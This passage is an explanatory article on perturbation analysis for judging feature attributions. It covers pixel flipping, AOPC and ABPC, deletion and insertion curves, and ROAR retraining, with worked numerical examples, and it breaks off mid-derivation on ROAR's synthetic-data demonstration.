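# Perturbation analysis of feature attributions: measuring correctness and compactness, from images to time series

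## What a feature attribution is, and when it counts as correct or compact

A feature attribution is a list of scores that rate how much each input of a machine learning model, such as a pixel, mattered to one prediction. Researchers use attributions to understand neural networks, which have too many learned parameters to interpret directly, and to catch networks that rely on accidental patterns in their training data. But attributions can be wrong, and perturbation analysis is the most popular way to check them. It developed alongside image classifiers in the 2010s, and researchers now also apply it to time series, such as recordings of engines, factory sensors, household appliances and hearts.

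### From a class score to a heatmap

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. For each input, it computes one number per class, called the class score. Most networks end with a softmax, which turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a network gives a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels a probability of 0.9 for the class "dog". An attribution for that prediction holds 50,176 scores, one per pixel. Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap that is bright where the scores are high.

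A univariate time series is one quantity measured $N$ times in a row, $x = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses $q_c$ for the probability the classifier gives class $c$, and $r = [r_1, \dots, r_N]$ for the attribution, where $r_i$ scores time point $i$. For a time series, the heatmap is a coloured strip behind the curve. If the series has several channels, every channel gets its own score at every time step.

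*TIMING* (2025) explicitly distinguishes methods that produce signed scores from those that produce unsigned ones. A positive signed score means that the input raised the probability of the class, and a negative one means that it lowered it. An unsigned score gives only the size of the effect. The distinction matters because perturbation analysis uses little besides the ranking of the inputs. If three inputs have signed scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.05, the input with −0.4 ranks last by signed value but second by size.

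Either way, a high score is a claim about the network, not about dogs or engines.

### How the common methods compute their scores

Dozens of attribution methods exist, and nine of them turn up again and again in the perturbation literature.

- Gradients, or saliency maps, are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each input. They measure how fast the score would move if that one input changed very slightly.
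- Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), begins at a neutral reference input, the baseline, which is often all zeros. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each average by the amount that input has changed. The scores add up to the difference between the two predictions.
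- SmoothGrad adds a little random noise to the input, computes a gradient map, repeats this many times and averages the maps.
- DeepLIFT compares the activation of every neuron on the real input with its activation on a baseline, and passes the differences back through the network until they reach the inputs.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and shares it out backwards among the neurons of each layer, under the rule that the total stays the same from layer to layer.
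- Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are coarse grids recording where in the input a learned pattern occurs. It weights each map by the gradient of the class score, adds the maps up and stretches the result to the size of the input.
- Feature occlusion, or feature ablation, overwrites one input (or one block of inputs) with a fill value, records how much the class score changes, restores the original and moves on to the next.
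- LIME switches off random parts of the input, collects the classifier's scores for many such altered copies, and fits a linear model to them. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.
- SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory: the average change in the score when a feature joins those already present, taken over every order in which the features could join. An exact calculation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ evaluations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, so in practice programs approximate.

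Occlusion, LIME and the general form of SHAP need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on classifiers that have no gradients. That is why *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses only ablation and sampled Shapley values. The drawback is computing time, at least for the Shapley values, though grouping neighbouring time points into segments reduces it considerably.

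The methods that go through the network's internals have a different weakness. According to the field guide *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), DeepLIFT and LRP can give the same features different scores in two networks that compute the same function, but Integrated Gradients cannot.

### Same prediction, different attributions

Methods can disagree without any of them containing an error. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the prediction is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each input equals the current value of the other, which averages 1/2 along the path, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2). With the baseline (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes and its gradient is 1 throughout, so the attribution is (0, 1).

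Both results are correct for their baselines, which differ in what the prediction is compared with. Any test that replaces inputs has the same ambiguity. Replacing $x_1$ with 0 reduces the prediction to 0, while replacing it with 1 leaves the prediction unchanged.

In real networks the disagreement is large. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with attributions. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often got conflicting results. The researchers also compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. For an image network, the rank correlation between the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

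That number probably overstates the problem a little, since a photograph contains thousands of pixels that hardly matter and their order is close to arbitrary. LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), which scored whole patches of the image instead of pixels, reached a correlation of 0.90. This explanation is harder to apply to the text results, because the researchers compared only the eleven top-ranked words, and most pairs of methods still put fewer than one in ten of them in the same position.

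Attribution methods also disagree on time series. Baer and colleagues show two visibly different heatmaps for the same prediction on a recording of engine noise, one from plain gradients and one from Gradient SHAP (which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines from the data). *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) gives a similar example in which different methods mark different time steps.

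It is hard to tell which attribution is correct because, unlike a classifier's predictions, attributions can't be checked against labels in the test data. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing such labels would require knowing the network's internal reasoning, which is what the attribution was supposed to reveal. Researchers can get around this by making artificial series and planting the feature that distinguishes the classes, as *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) does, but in real-world recordings that feature isn't known in advance.

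A vote among methods also can't establish which attribution is correct, since several methods may share a flaw. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting attributions. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

### Correctness, compactness and plausibility

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) provides the usual vocabulary for judging attributions. It reviews 361 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020 and divides explanation quality into twelve properties. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, a third supported it only with examples that looked convincing.

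Nauta and colleagues define correctness as how faithful an explanation is to the model. For an attribution, this means that the inputs with high scores are the ones the network used. Many papers call this property faithfulness or fidelity, but Nauta and colleagues use "fidelity" for a weaker property, that an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, which it could do by quite different reasoning. Correctness does not depend on whether the prediction is right. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, an attribution is correct if it shows which inputs led to that mistake.

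Compactness is the size of the explanation. Nauta and colleagues argue that an explanation should be short, sparse and free of repetition because human attention is limited. One way to measure compactness is to count how many top-ranked inputs must be removed before the classifier's decision changes. Similarly, Baer and colleagues consider an attribution compact if removing just a few highly ranked time points makes the prediction collapse.

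Compactness in the sense of Baer and colleagues depends on the network as well as on the attribution. For example, one network might base its prediction on 10 of 500 time points and another on 300. Even if both attributions are perfectly correct, removing the top ten points makes the first prediction collapse but barely changes the second. A measure that rewards a fast fall will therefore score the second attribution lower because its network uses more time points. Nauta and colleagues note that such measures assume a few features carry most of the importance, and they recommend comparing every result with a random ranking. The comparison helps, but a single number for correctness and compactness together still cannot distinguish a bad attribution from a correct one for a network that relies on many features.

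Compactness also differs from completeness, which means explaining the whole output. An attribution that highlights only one relevant pixel is compact and may be correct, but it probably leaves most of the prediction unexplained.

Plausibility is whether the explanation looks reasonable to a person. In the twelve-part scheme it is called coherence, meaning agreement with background knowledge and common belief. An explanation can have either plausibility or correctness without the other. The standard example of a correct but implausible explanation involves a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow looks wrong to anyone who expects to see the animal, but it accurately shows how a bad classifier works. For the opposite case, Nauta and colleagues cite work showing that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge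 detector, a simple image filter with no access to the network. People see the outline of the object and mistake it for the network's evidence.

A person looking at a strange heatmap therefore cannot tell whether the attribution or the network has failed. Dembinsky and colleagues add a more worrying case, in which a sensible-looking map builds trust in a flawed network. They still regard studies with people as the gold standard for judging whether explanations help anyone, but that is a separate question from whether the explanations are correct. Even papers that introduce methods can blur the two questions. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that averaging over noisy copies of the input improves the "visual coherence" of maps from Integrated Gradients, which makes the maps easier to read but does not show that they are correct.

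With time series, people often can't use plausibility even as a rough guide. Although most people can find the dog in a photograph, very few could look at 500 readings of engine noise and say which ones should matter.

### The datasets that recur

Most tests on time series draw on the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series maintained by researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Four of its larger datasets are used very often. The table gives their make-up, as reported by Baer and colleagues, and the test accuracy of the two deep convolutional networks that team trained, ResNet and InceptionTime.

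| Dataset | Content | Classes | Points per series | Training / test series | Smallest and largest class (training) | Test accuracy, ResNet / InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | engine noise | 2 | 500 | 3,601 / 1,320 | 49%, 51% | 93.7% / 95.2% |
| FordB | engine noise | 2 | 500 | 3,636 / 810 | 49%, 51% | 80.4% / 84.9% |
| Wafer | sensors in chip manufacturing | 2 | 152 | 1,000 / 6,164 | 10%, 90% | 99.3% / 99.8% |
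| ElectricDevices | household electricity use | 7 | 96 | 8,926 / 7,711 | 6%, 27% | 71.6% / 70.2% |

In the two Ford datasets, the classifier decides whether an engine shows a particular fault. The FordB test series come from noisier conditions than its training series, which probably accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. Wafer is badly imbalanced, with 89% of its test series in the larger class, so an average over all of Wafer mostly reflects that class.

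Baer and colleagues always explain the class that the network predicted, even when that class is wrong, so a fair share of the attributions on datasets such as FordB and ElectricDevices explain wrong predictions.

Two sets of fetal electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) from the same archive also recur. Each ECG has 750 points and belongs to one of 42 classes, a much finer division than in the other four sets. Series in the archive typically have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a zero in an engine recording is an average reading, not silence.

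To test an attribution on any of these datasets, a researcher overwrites the highest-ranked inputs with values that should carry no information, then runs the classifier again. If the attribution is correct, the class score should fall. If it is also compact, the score should fall after only a few replacements.

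## Removing the most relevant pixels first, 2015 to 2017

A group of researchers, mostly in Berlin, first used this kind of test to check their own attribution method. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP and tested its heatmaps with a procedure called pixel flipping. In the same year, largely the same people turned pixel flipping into a general test with a numerical score.

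### Flipping the pixels of handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues worked with MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They rescaled the images so that white is −1 and black is 1. Nearly every pixel is close to one of those values, so multiplying a pixel by −1 turns ink into blank paper or the reverse. The network they tested was 99.2% accurate.

They computed an LRP heatmap for the true digit, flipped the pixels with the highest scores first, and plotted the network's output as more pixels changed. Averaged over all ten digits, the score for the true class fell fast, and another digit's score eventually overtook it. When they began with the pixels whose LRP scores were closest to zero, the score for the true class fell much more slowly. The second curve is necessary because any classifier fails once enough of the image is wrong, so only the difference between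 the curves suggests that the heatmap ranks the pixels sensibly.

Digits also show why a heatmap shouldn't be graded by how well it covers the object. A 3 differs from an 8 in having blank space on its left, so blank pixels can be strong evidence for a 3. When Bach and colleagues flipped only the highest-scoring pixels outside the digit, the score for the true class again fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights. An outline of the digit would have marked those pixels as irrelevant.

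They also tried the reverse. For images of threes, they computed the heatmaps for the class "8" and flipped the pixels with the most negative scores, which count against an 8. Partway through, the network classified the threes as eights. The procedure worked less well for turning fours into nines. It produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

Bach and colleagues called this analysis "semi-quantitative", which seems fair. They had curves but no summary number, they tested only LRP, and they acknowledged that an easy geometric task like digit recognition mildly favours their method. Flipping also doesn't carry over to photographs, because a mid-grey pixel has the value 0 on their scale and multiplying it by −1 leaves it unchanged. Bach and colleagues pointed out that replacing pixels with a fixed colour has a similar problem, since a grey box hides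 a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

### The ordering, the recursion and the area

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) removed both restrictions. Their version replaces whole regions instead of single pixels and accepts any rule for choosing the replacement values.

The heatmap first becomes an ordered list of $L$ regions,

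$$\mathcal{O} = (r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L).$$

If $H(x, f, r)$ is the score that the attribution method gives to region $r$ of image $x$ under the classifier $f$, the list satisfies

$$i < j \iff H(x, f, r_i) > H(x, f, r_j).$$

So $r_1$ is the most relevant region and $r_L$ the least relevant on the list. Only the ranking matters from here on, so scores of 100, 2 and 1 give the same result as 3, 2 and 1.

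The regions then lose their content one after another, most relevant first (MoRF):

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L.$$

The perturbation method $g$ takes the image from the previous step and overwrites region $r_k$. The replacements therefore accumulate, unlike in feature occlusion, which restores each input before replacing the next. The order of the regions comes from the original image and stays fixed, even if the first few replacements change which of the remaining regions matter.

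The classifier scores every image in this sequence, and the scores form the perturbation curve. Samek and colleagues summarise it by the area over the curve, the AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the dataset. For a single image, the AOPC is the average fall in the score over all steps, counting the untouched image as step 0.

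Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.95 for "dog", and an attribution method ranks five regions.

| Regions replaced ($k$) | Score for "dog" | Fall from the original score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

The falls add up to 3.65, and dividing by six gives an AOPC of 0.608. If the score had stayed at 0.95 until the last region and then dropped to 0.10, the AOPC would have been 0.85 / 6, or 0.142. Both curves start and end at the same height, so the AOPC differs only because of how early the score falls.

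Other papers report the area under the curve instead. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) calls this measure "explanation selectivity" and replaces patches of 4 by 4 pixels with black. For one image, the areas over and under the curve carry the same information. The average height of the curve in the table is 0.342, and 0.95 − 0.342 is again 0.608. A good attribution has a large area over the MoRF curve and a small area under it.

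### LRP against deconvolution and gradients

Samek and colleagues used the AOPC to compare LRP with two older kinds of heatmap, plain gradient maps and deconvolution. They call the gradient method sensitivity analysis. Deconvolution, by Zeiler and Fergus, sends the network's output backwards through its layers, reusing the learned weights, to produce a pattern at the pixel level. It discards negative signals on the way, so its heatmaps can't show evidence against a class.

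The test covered 5,040 images from each of three datasets. ILSVRC2012, which comes from ImageNet, contains photographs of objects, while SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes, such as abbeys and mountains. One network, trained on ImageNet, classified the objects, and a second, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. All heatmaps explained the class the network predicted, so the test needed no labels.

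Each region was a block of 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image. Samek and colleagues replaced the top 100 regions, 15.7% of the image, with colours drawn at random from a uniform distribution. They repeated this ten times to average out the effect of the random colours, and also replaced regions in random order as a baseline. They used random colours because a region should count as highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, not just if one particular replacement happens to confuse the network.

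LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network's training on MIT Places. The SUN397 photographs lay outside the range of that training data, where the network's gradients are unreliable. Their explanation seems plausible, because the same network's gradient maps did beat the random order on MIT Places, at least for the first replacements.

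The inventors of LRP also designed the test that LRP won, which is a little awkward. They answer that the test doesn't use LRP's main rule, which keeps relevance constant from layer to layer, and that they took the settings for LRP from the earlier paper without tuning them. Both points are reasonable. But LRP had only two competitors, and one of them, gradients, wasn't really built for the task. Samek and colleagues say that gradients address a slightly different problem from finding the regions that the prediction depends on.

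*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warns that perturbation analysis can't be the only criterion for judging attribution methods, because it would be easy to design a method that optimises it directly. Occlusion methods already come close to doing this, since they compute their scores by removing parts of the input. They have ranked below LRP on other criteria.

*Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned* (Samek et al., 2017), the journal version, repeated the comparison with blocks of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels per side to check the effect of region size. A version of LRP came first at every size, which makes the main result more convincing. The other two methods changed order, with deconvolution beating gradient maps only when blocks were 9 or 19 pixels per side. This is probably because deconvolution heatmaps tend to show the shapes of the network's filters, which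 are 11 pixels wide in the networks tested. Perturbing a block of about that size removes everything a filter responds to, while perturbing a single pixel barely affects its response. Block size can therefore decide which of two methods looks more correct, even though it has nothing to do with the attributions.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the test with a newer image network, GoogleNet, and then applied it to 4,154 documents from online newsgroups. In the image test they replaced blocks of pixels with noise and recorded the fall in the class score. For the documents they deleted words by setting the corresponding inputs to zero, and recorded the fall in accuracy. LRP beat gradient maps on both images and documents. But the two experiments share little more than the MoRF order, so their numbers are not comparable.

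### File size, entropy and the later reading of the curve

Besides the AOPC, Samek and colleagues measured the complexity of each heatmap. They believed that a good heatmap should have low complexity: it should be sparse, not look random, and highlight only the relevant parts of the image. This is close to what later authors call compactness. They measured it without running the classifier, by saving each heatmap as an image file and checking the file size. Noise compresses badly, so a scattered heatmap makes a larger file than a clean one.

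| Average heatmap file size (KB) | Gradients | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012, PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places, PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012, JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

LRP again came first and gradient maps last. The LRP heatmaps were also the least complex, as measured by the entropy of the heatmap image.

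Entropy is low when a few parts of the heatmap hold most of the relevance and high when the relevance is spread out. A common way to compute it is to divide the absolute attribution scores by their sum to get shares $p_i$, then calculate $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With five regions, the result is 0 if one region holds all the relevance and $\log 5$, or about 1.61, if all five hold the same amount. Neither entropy nor file size depends on whether the heatmap is right, so a heatmap with a single bright dot in an irrelevant corner would do very well on both.

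Samek and colleagues therefore had one measure for correctness and an auxiliary one for complexity. Later authors often merge the two. Baer and colleagues credit Samek's team with introducing perturbation analysis, and describe the area under or over the curve as a joint measure of correctness and compactness. This reading isn't in the 2015 paper. Nauta and colleagues take a middle position. They list step-by-step removal under both correctness and compactness, but they measure compactness by the number of removals that changes the decision, which is a single point on the curve rather than an area. They list entropy under a different property, which concerns how noisy an explanation is and how easy it is to memorise.

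Some of the original researchers still use the two measures separately. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) applied pixel flipping and entropy to several attribution methods. The best settings sometimes differed between the two. For SmoothGrad on MNIST, the best noise level was 0.32 by pixel flipping and 0.03 by entropy.

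Measuring compactness separately with entropy can also go wrong, because entropy can miss the noise it is supposed to detect. Maeß and colleagues found low entropy in SmoothGrad heatmaps with very little smoothing, even though these heatmaps are visibly unstable. A few pixels with extreme scores hold nearly all of the relevance, so noise in the other pixels barely affects the entropy.

### Two perfect rankings with different scores

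The joint reading has a more serious problem, because the speed of the fall also depends on how many inputs the network uses. Suppose two classifiers each give an image of five regions a score of 1, and both have perfect attributions. Classifier A relies on only one region, and its score drops to 0 when that region is removed. Classifier B relies equally on all five regions, and its score drops by 0.2 with each one removed.

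Classifier A's scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The drops from the first score add up to 5, so the AOPC is 5/6, or 0.833. Classifier B's scores are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0. The drops add up to 3, so the AOPC is 0.5. Both attributions are correct, so the difference of 0.333 comes entirely from the classifiers.

The difference in scores does reflect compactness, since the explanation for A is shorter, but that compactness is a property of the classifier and not of the attribution method. All five regions matter equally to classifier B, so every possible order gives the same curve and an AOPC of 0.5. For classifier A, a random order gives 0.5 on average. An AOPC of 0.5 could therefore come from a perfect attribution for B or from an attribution for A that is no better than random.

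Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, make the same argument with two linear models that have four inputs, each equal to 1. The first model has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In a linear model the correct attribution is each weight times its input, so there is no doubt about the right answer. Removing the inputs in the correct order gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. (Edin and colleagues leave out step 0 and divide by the number of removals, which makes their values slightly higher than those from Samek's formula.)

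The best possible AOPC also depends on how a model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs either of two inputs with one that needs both. In the "either" model, removing the first input changes nothing, and removing the second makes the output fall. In the "both" model, removing one input causes the full fall. With two such pairs of inputs, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the best possible AOPC is 0.6 for the "either" model and 0.925 for the "both" model.

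Real networks differ just as much. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal on short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. The best achievable AOPC averaged around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They suggest rescaling each score by the worst and best values that any order could reach:

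$$\frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{worst}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{best}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{worst}}}$$

An exact search is feasible only for very short texts, because the number of possible orders grows as the factorial of the number of features. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use an approximate search. Rescaling can't help in extreme cases such as classifier B in the five-region example, where the best and worst values are both 0.5 and the formula divides zero by zero. Edin and colleagues also recommend using entropy to measure how many features a model relies on, so that this number no longer affects the measure of correctness. Samek and colleagues started with roughly the same separation between the two measures.

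How much of the 2015 experiment survives this? The main result mostly does. It compares attribution methods on the same network and the same images, where the limits are identical for every method. On five text datasets, Edin and colleagues found that rescaling left the order of attribution methods within one model largely unchanged, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Across models the correlation fell as low as 0.25. (Both figures are for removal in MoRF order.)

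Samek and colleagues also concluded, on weaker grounds, that heatmaps are better on ILSVRC2012 than on the two scene datasets, because the AOPC was higher. They explained that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, whereas the background matters less in photographs of objects. But this is the same difference as between classifiers B and A, and it would lower the AOPC for scenes even if every heatmap were perfect.

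They also followed a network during its training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the AOPC tracked its accuracy. They took this as first evidence that heatmap quality could help judge a network without labelled data. The correlation may be useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps improved. A better-trained network may rely on fewer regions. It may also be more confident, so that its score starts higher and can fall further.

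### Removing the least relevant regions first

An appendix to the 2015 preprint introduces the opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF). The only change in the recursion is that it works through the list from the end:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_{L+1-k}\right).$$

If the ranking is good, the LeRF curve should stay almost flat at first and drop only when the replacements reach the important regions. Samek and colleagues combine the two orders into the area between the perturbation curves, or ABPC:

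$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Suppose the dog photograph has LeRF scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10. Apart from chance differences between two draws of noise, the last score has to match the last MoRF score, because by then both orders have replaced all five regions. The gaps between the curves are 0, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80, 0.50 and 0, which add up to 2.40. Dividing by the six scores gives an ABPC of 0.40. Subtracting the average fall in LeRF order, 0.208, from the AOPC of 0.608 gives the same result.

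The subtraction corrects for damage unrelated to relevance. If a patch of noise lowers the score wherever it is placed, it lowers both curves, and the gap between them grows only to the extent that the location matters. The ABPC still depends on the classifier. In the five-region example, the perfect attribution for classifier A has an ABPC of 0.667, while every attribution for classifier B scores 0 because its two curves are identical.

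Samek and colleagues did not use the ABPC to rank attribution methods. They used it to choose a perturbation method. In their view, an ideal one removes information without adding false structure, and without pushing the image far away from the kind of image the network knows. They compared four candidates on SUN397, always with LRP heatmaps:

- uniform noise, which draws every colour with equal probability;
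- noise from a Dirichlet distribution, which they adjusted to match the colours of natural images;
- a constant, namely the average colour at that position over all images;
- a Gaussian blur, the only candidate that keeps some of the local content.

Blurring did not remove enough information, so the MoRF curve stayed fairly flat. Using a constant value did little better, because the network was robust to the loss of more and more relevant regions. Both kinds of noise made the LeRF curve fall faster as well, which is a drawback, but the MoRF curve fell so much further that the area between the two curves was significantly larger.

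This result supports the use of noise in the main experiment, but the reasoning is partly circular. The preprint uses LRP heatmaps to select noise as a good way of removing information, then uses uniform noise to show that LRP makes the best heatmaps. All the image comparisons between attribution methods use uniform noise, so they can't show whether LRP's advantage would be as large with blurring or a constant. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that the ABPC depends on the heatmap, the classifier and the perturbation method. It can be used to judge one of them only if the other two stay fixed and are good enough to trust.

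The team's view of noise also changed. In the appendix, they call for replacements that keep the image close to natural ones, which uniform noise clearly doesn't do. In the journal version, Samek et al. present this as an advantage because uniform noise treats all regions equally, makes no assumptions about what images look like, and tests the classifier on inputs unlike its training data. Critics soon objected that the score may fall just because the input has become strange. The journal version also leaves out the appendix with the LeRF order, although the gap between the two curves returned in later work as the degradation score, this time to judge attributions.

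## Objections to pixel removal and the repairs proposed, 2018 to 2025

Replacing pixels with random colours, grey boxes or blurred patches produces images unlike anything in a network's training data. If the class score then falls, the network may have lost the evidence it was using, or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted its prediction. The perturbation curve looks the same in both cases. This problem, called distribution shift, has been the main objection to perturbation analysis since 2018. Researchers also found that the shape of the removed area, the replacement value and the order of removal can each change which attribution method ranks best.

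### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced a popular pair of tests, deletion and insertion, to evaluate the attribution method it proposed. The method, also called RISE, dims random parts of an image many times and gives each pixel the average class score of the versions in which it stayed visible.

Deletion is the same test as MoRF. It is scored by the area under the curve, and a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds the image's pixels back, most relevant first. A good attribution makes the class score rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

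Insertion is the LeRF test run backwards. Adding the top 20% of pixels to a canvas gives the same image as replacing the bottom 80% with that canvas, so the two curves have the same area if the replacement values match. However, Petsiuk and colleagues used different values for their insertion and deletion tests. They inserted pixels into a heavily blurred copy of the image because a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, an oval patch on a grey background may look like a balloon. For deletion they used a constant value because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

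The aim of deletion has been described as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This is slightly worrying, because the pixels whose replacement disrupts the network's prediction are not necessarily the ones that led to the original prediction.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion begins at the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, while insertion begins at an arbitrary image far from it. It also found that insertion gives better scores to attributions spread over a wide area, and deletion to sharp ones. RISE did best on insertion and the paper's new method did best on deletion, so reporting only one of the two tests partly determines which method ranks first.

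### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to eliminate distribution shift by training a new network on the damaged images. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has three steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
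3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so these pixels are no longer unusual inputs. If its accuracy is still poor, the missing pixels probably held information that the rest of the image doesn't contain.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods with ResNet-50 networks on three collections of photographs. They trained five networks for every setting. They used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector, as controls.

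Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the original network's unfamiliarity with the altered images rather than a lack of usable information.

Many attribution methods did worse than the random ranking. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks with the top 90% of pixels removed. Lower accuracy means a better attribution.

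| Ranking | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 (dishes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Sobel filter | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad on gradients | 9.23% | 15.69% | 10.41% |

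SmoothGrad-Squared squares each of SmoothGrad's noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. Both did far better than the other methods. Ordinary SmoothGrad did very poorly: on Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 65.02%, almost as high as on untouched images.

This sounds devastating for gradients and Integrated Gradients, but part of the result comes from how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed scores. After the removal of the top 90%, the pixels that remain are those with the most negative scores, and these may matter as much as the most positive ones. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, which removes the sign, the basic methods did slightly better than random. (Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.)

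The standard objection to ROAR is that it tests the wrong network. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by their ears, and an attribution correctly marks the ears. A new network, trained on dogs without ears, can learn to use tails instead, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the correct attribution a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) distinguishes the AOPC, which measures one particular network, from ROAR, which measures a series of retrained networks and so indicates which features matter in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that ROAR evaluates a different network. They argued that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were still very likely informative to the original network, but that unchanged accuracy could also mean the same information is available elsewhere.

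Their own demonstration on artificial data has this problem. They generated 16 features as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

where the class depends on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate noise for each feature. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so only four features contain any trace of the class. Hooker and colleagues then removed the other 12 features first, as if an attribution had got everything backwards. The accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, but that of retrained models did not fall until all 12 had gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had rewarded a completely wrong ranking.

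But the fixed model does use those 12 features. Solving for its weights gives

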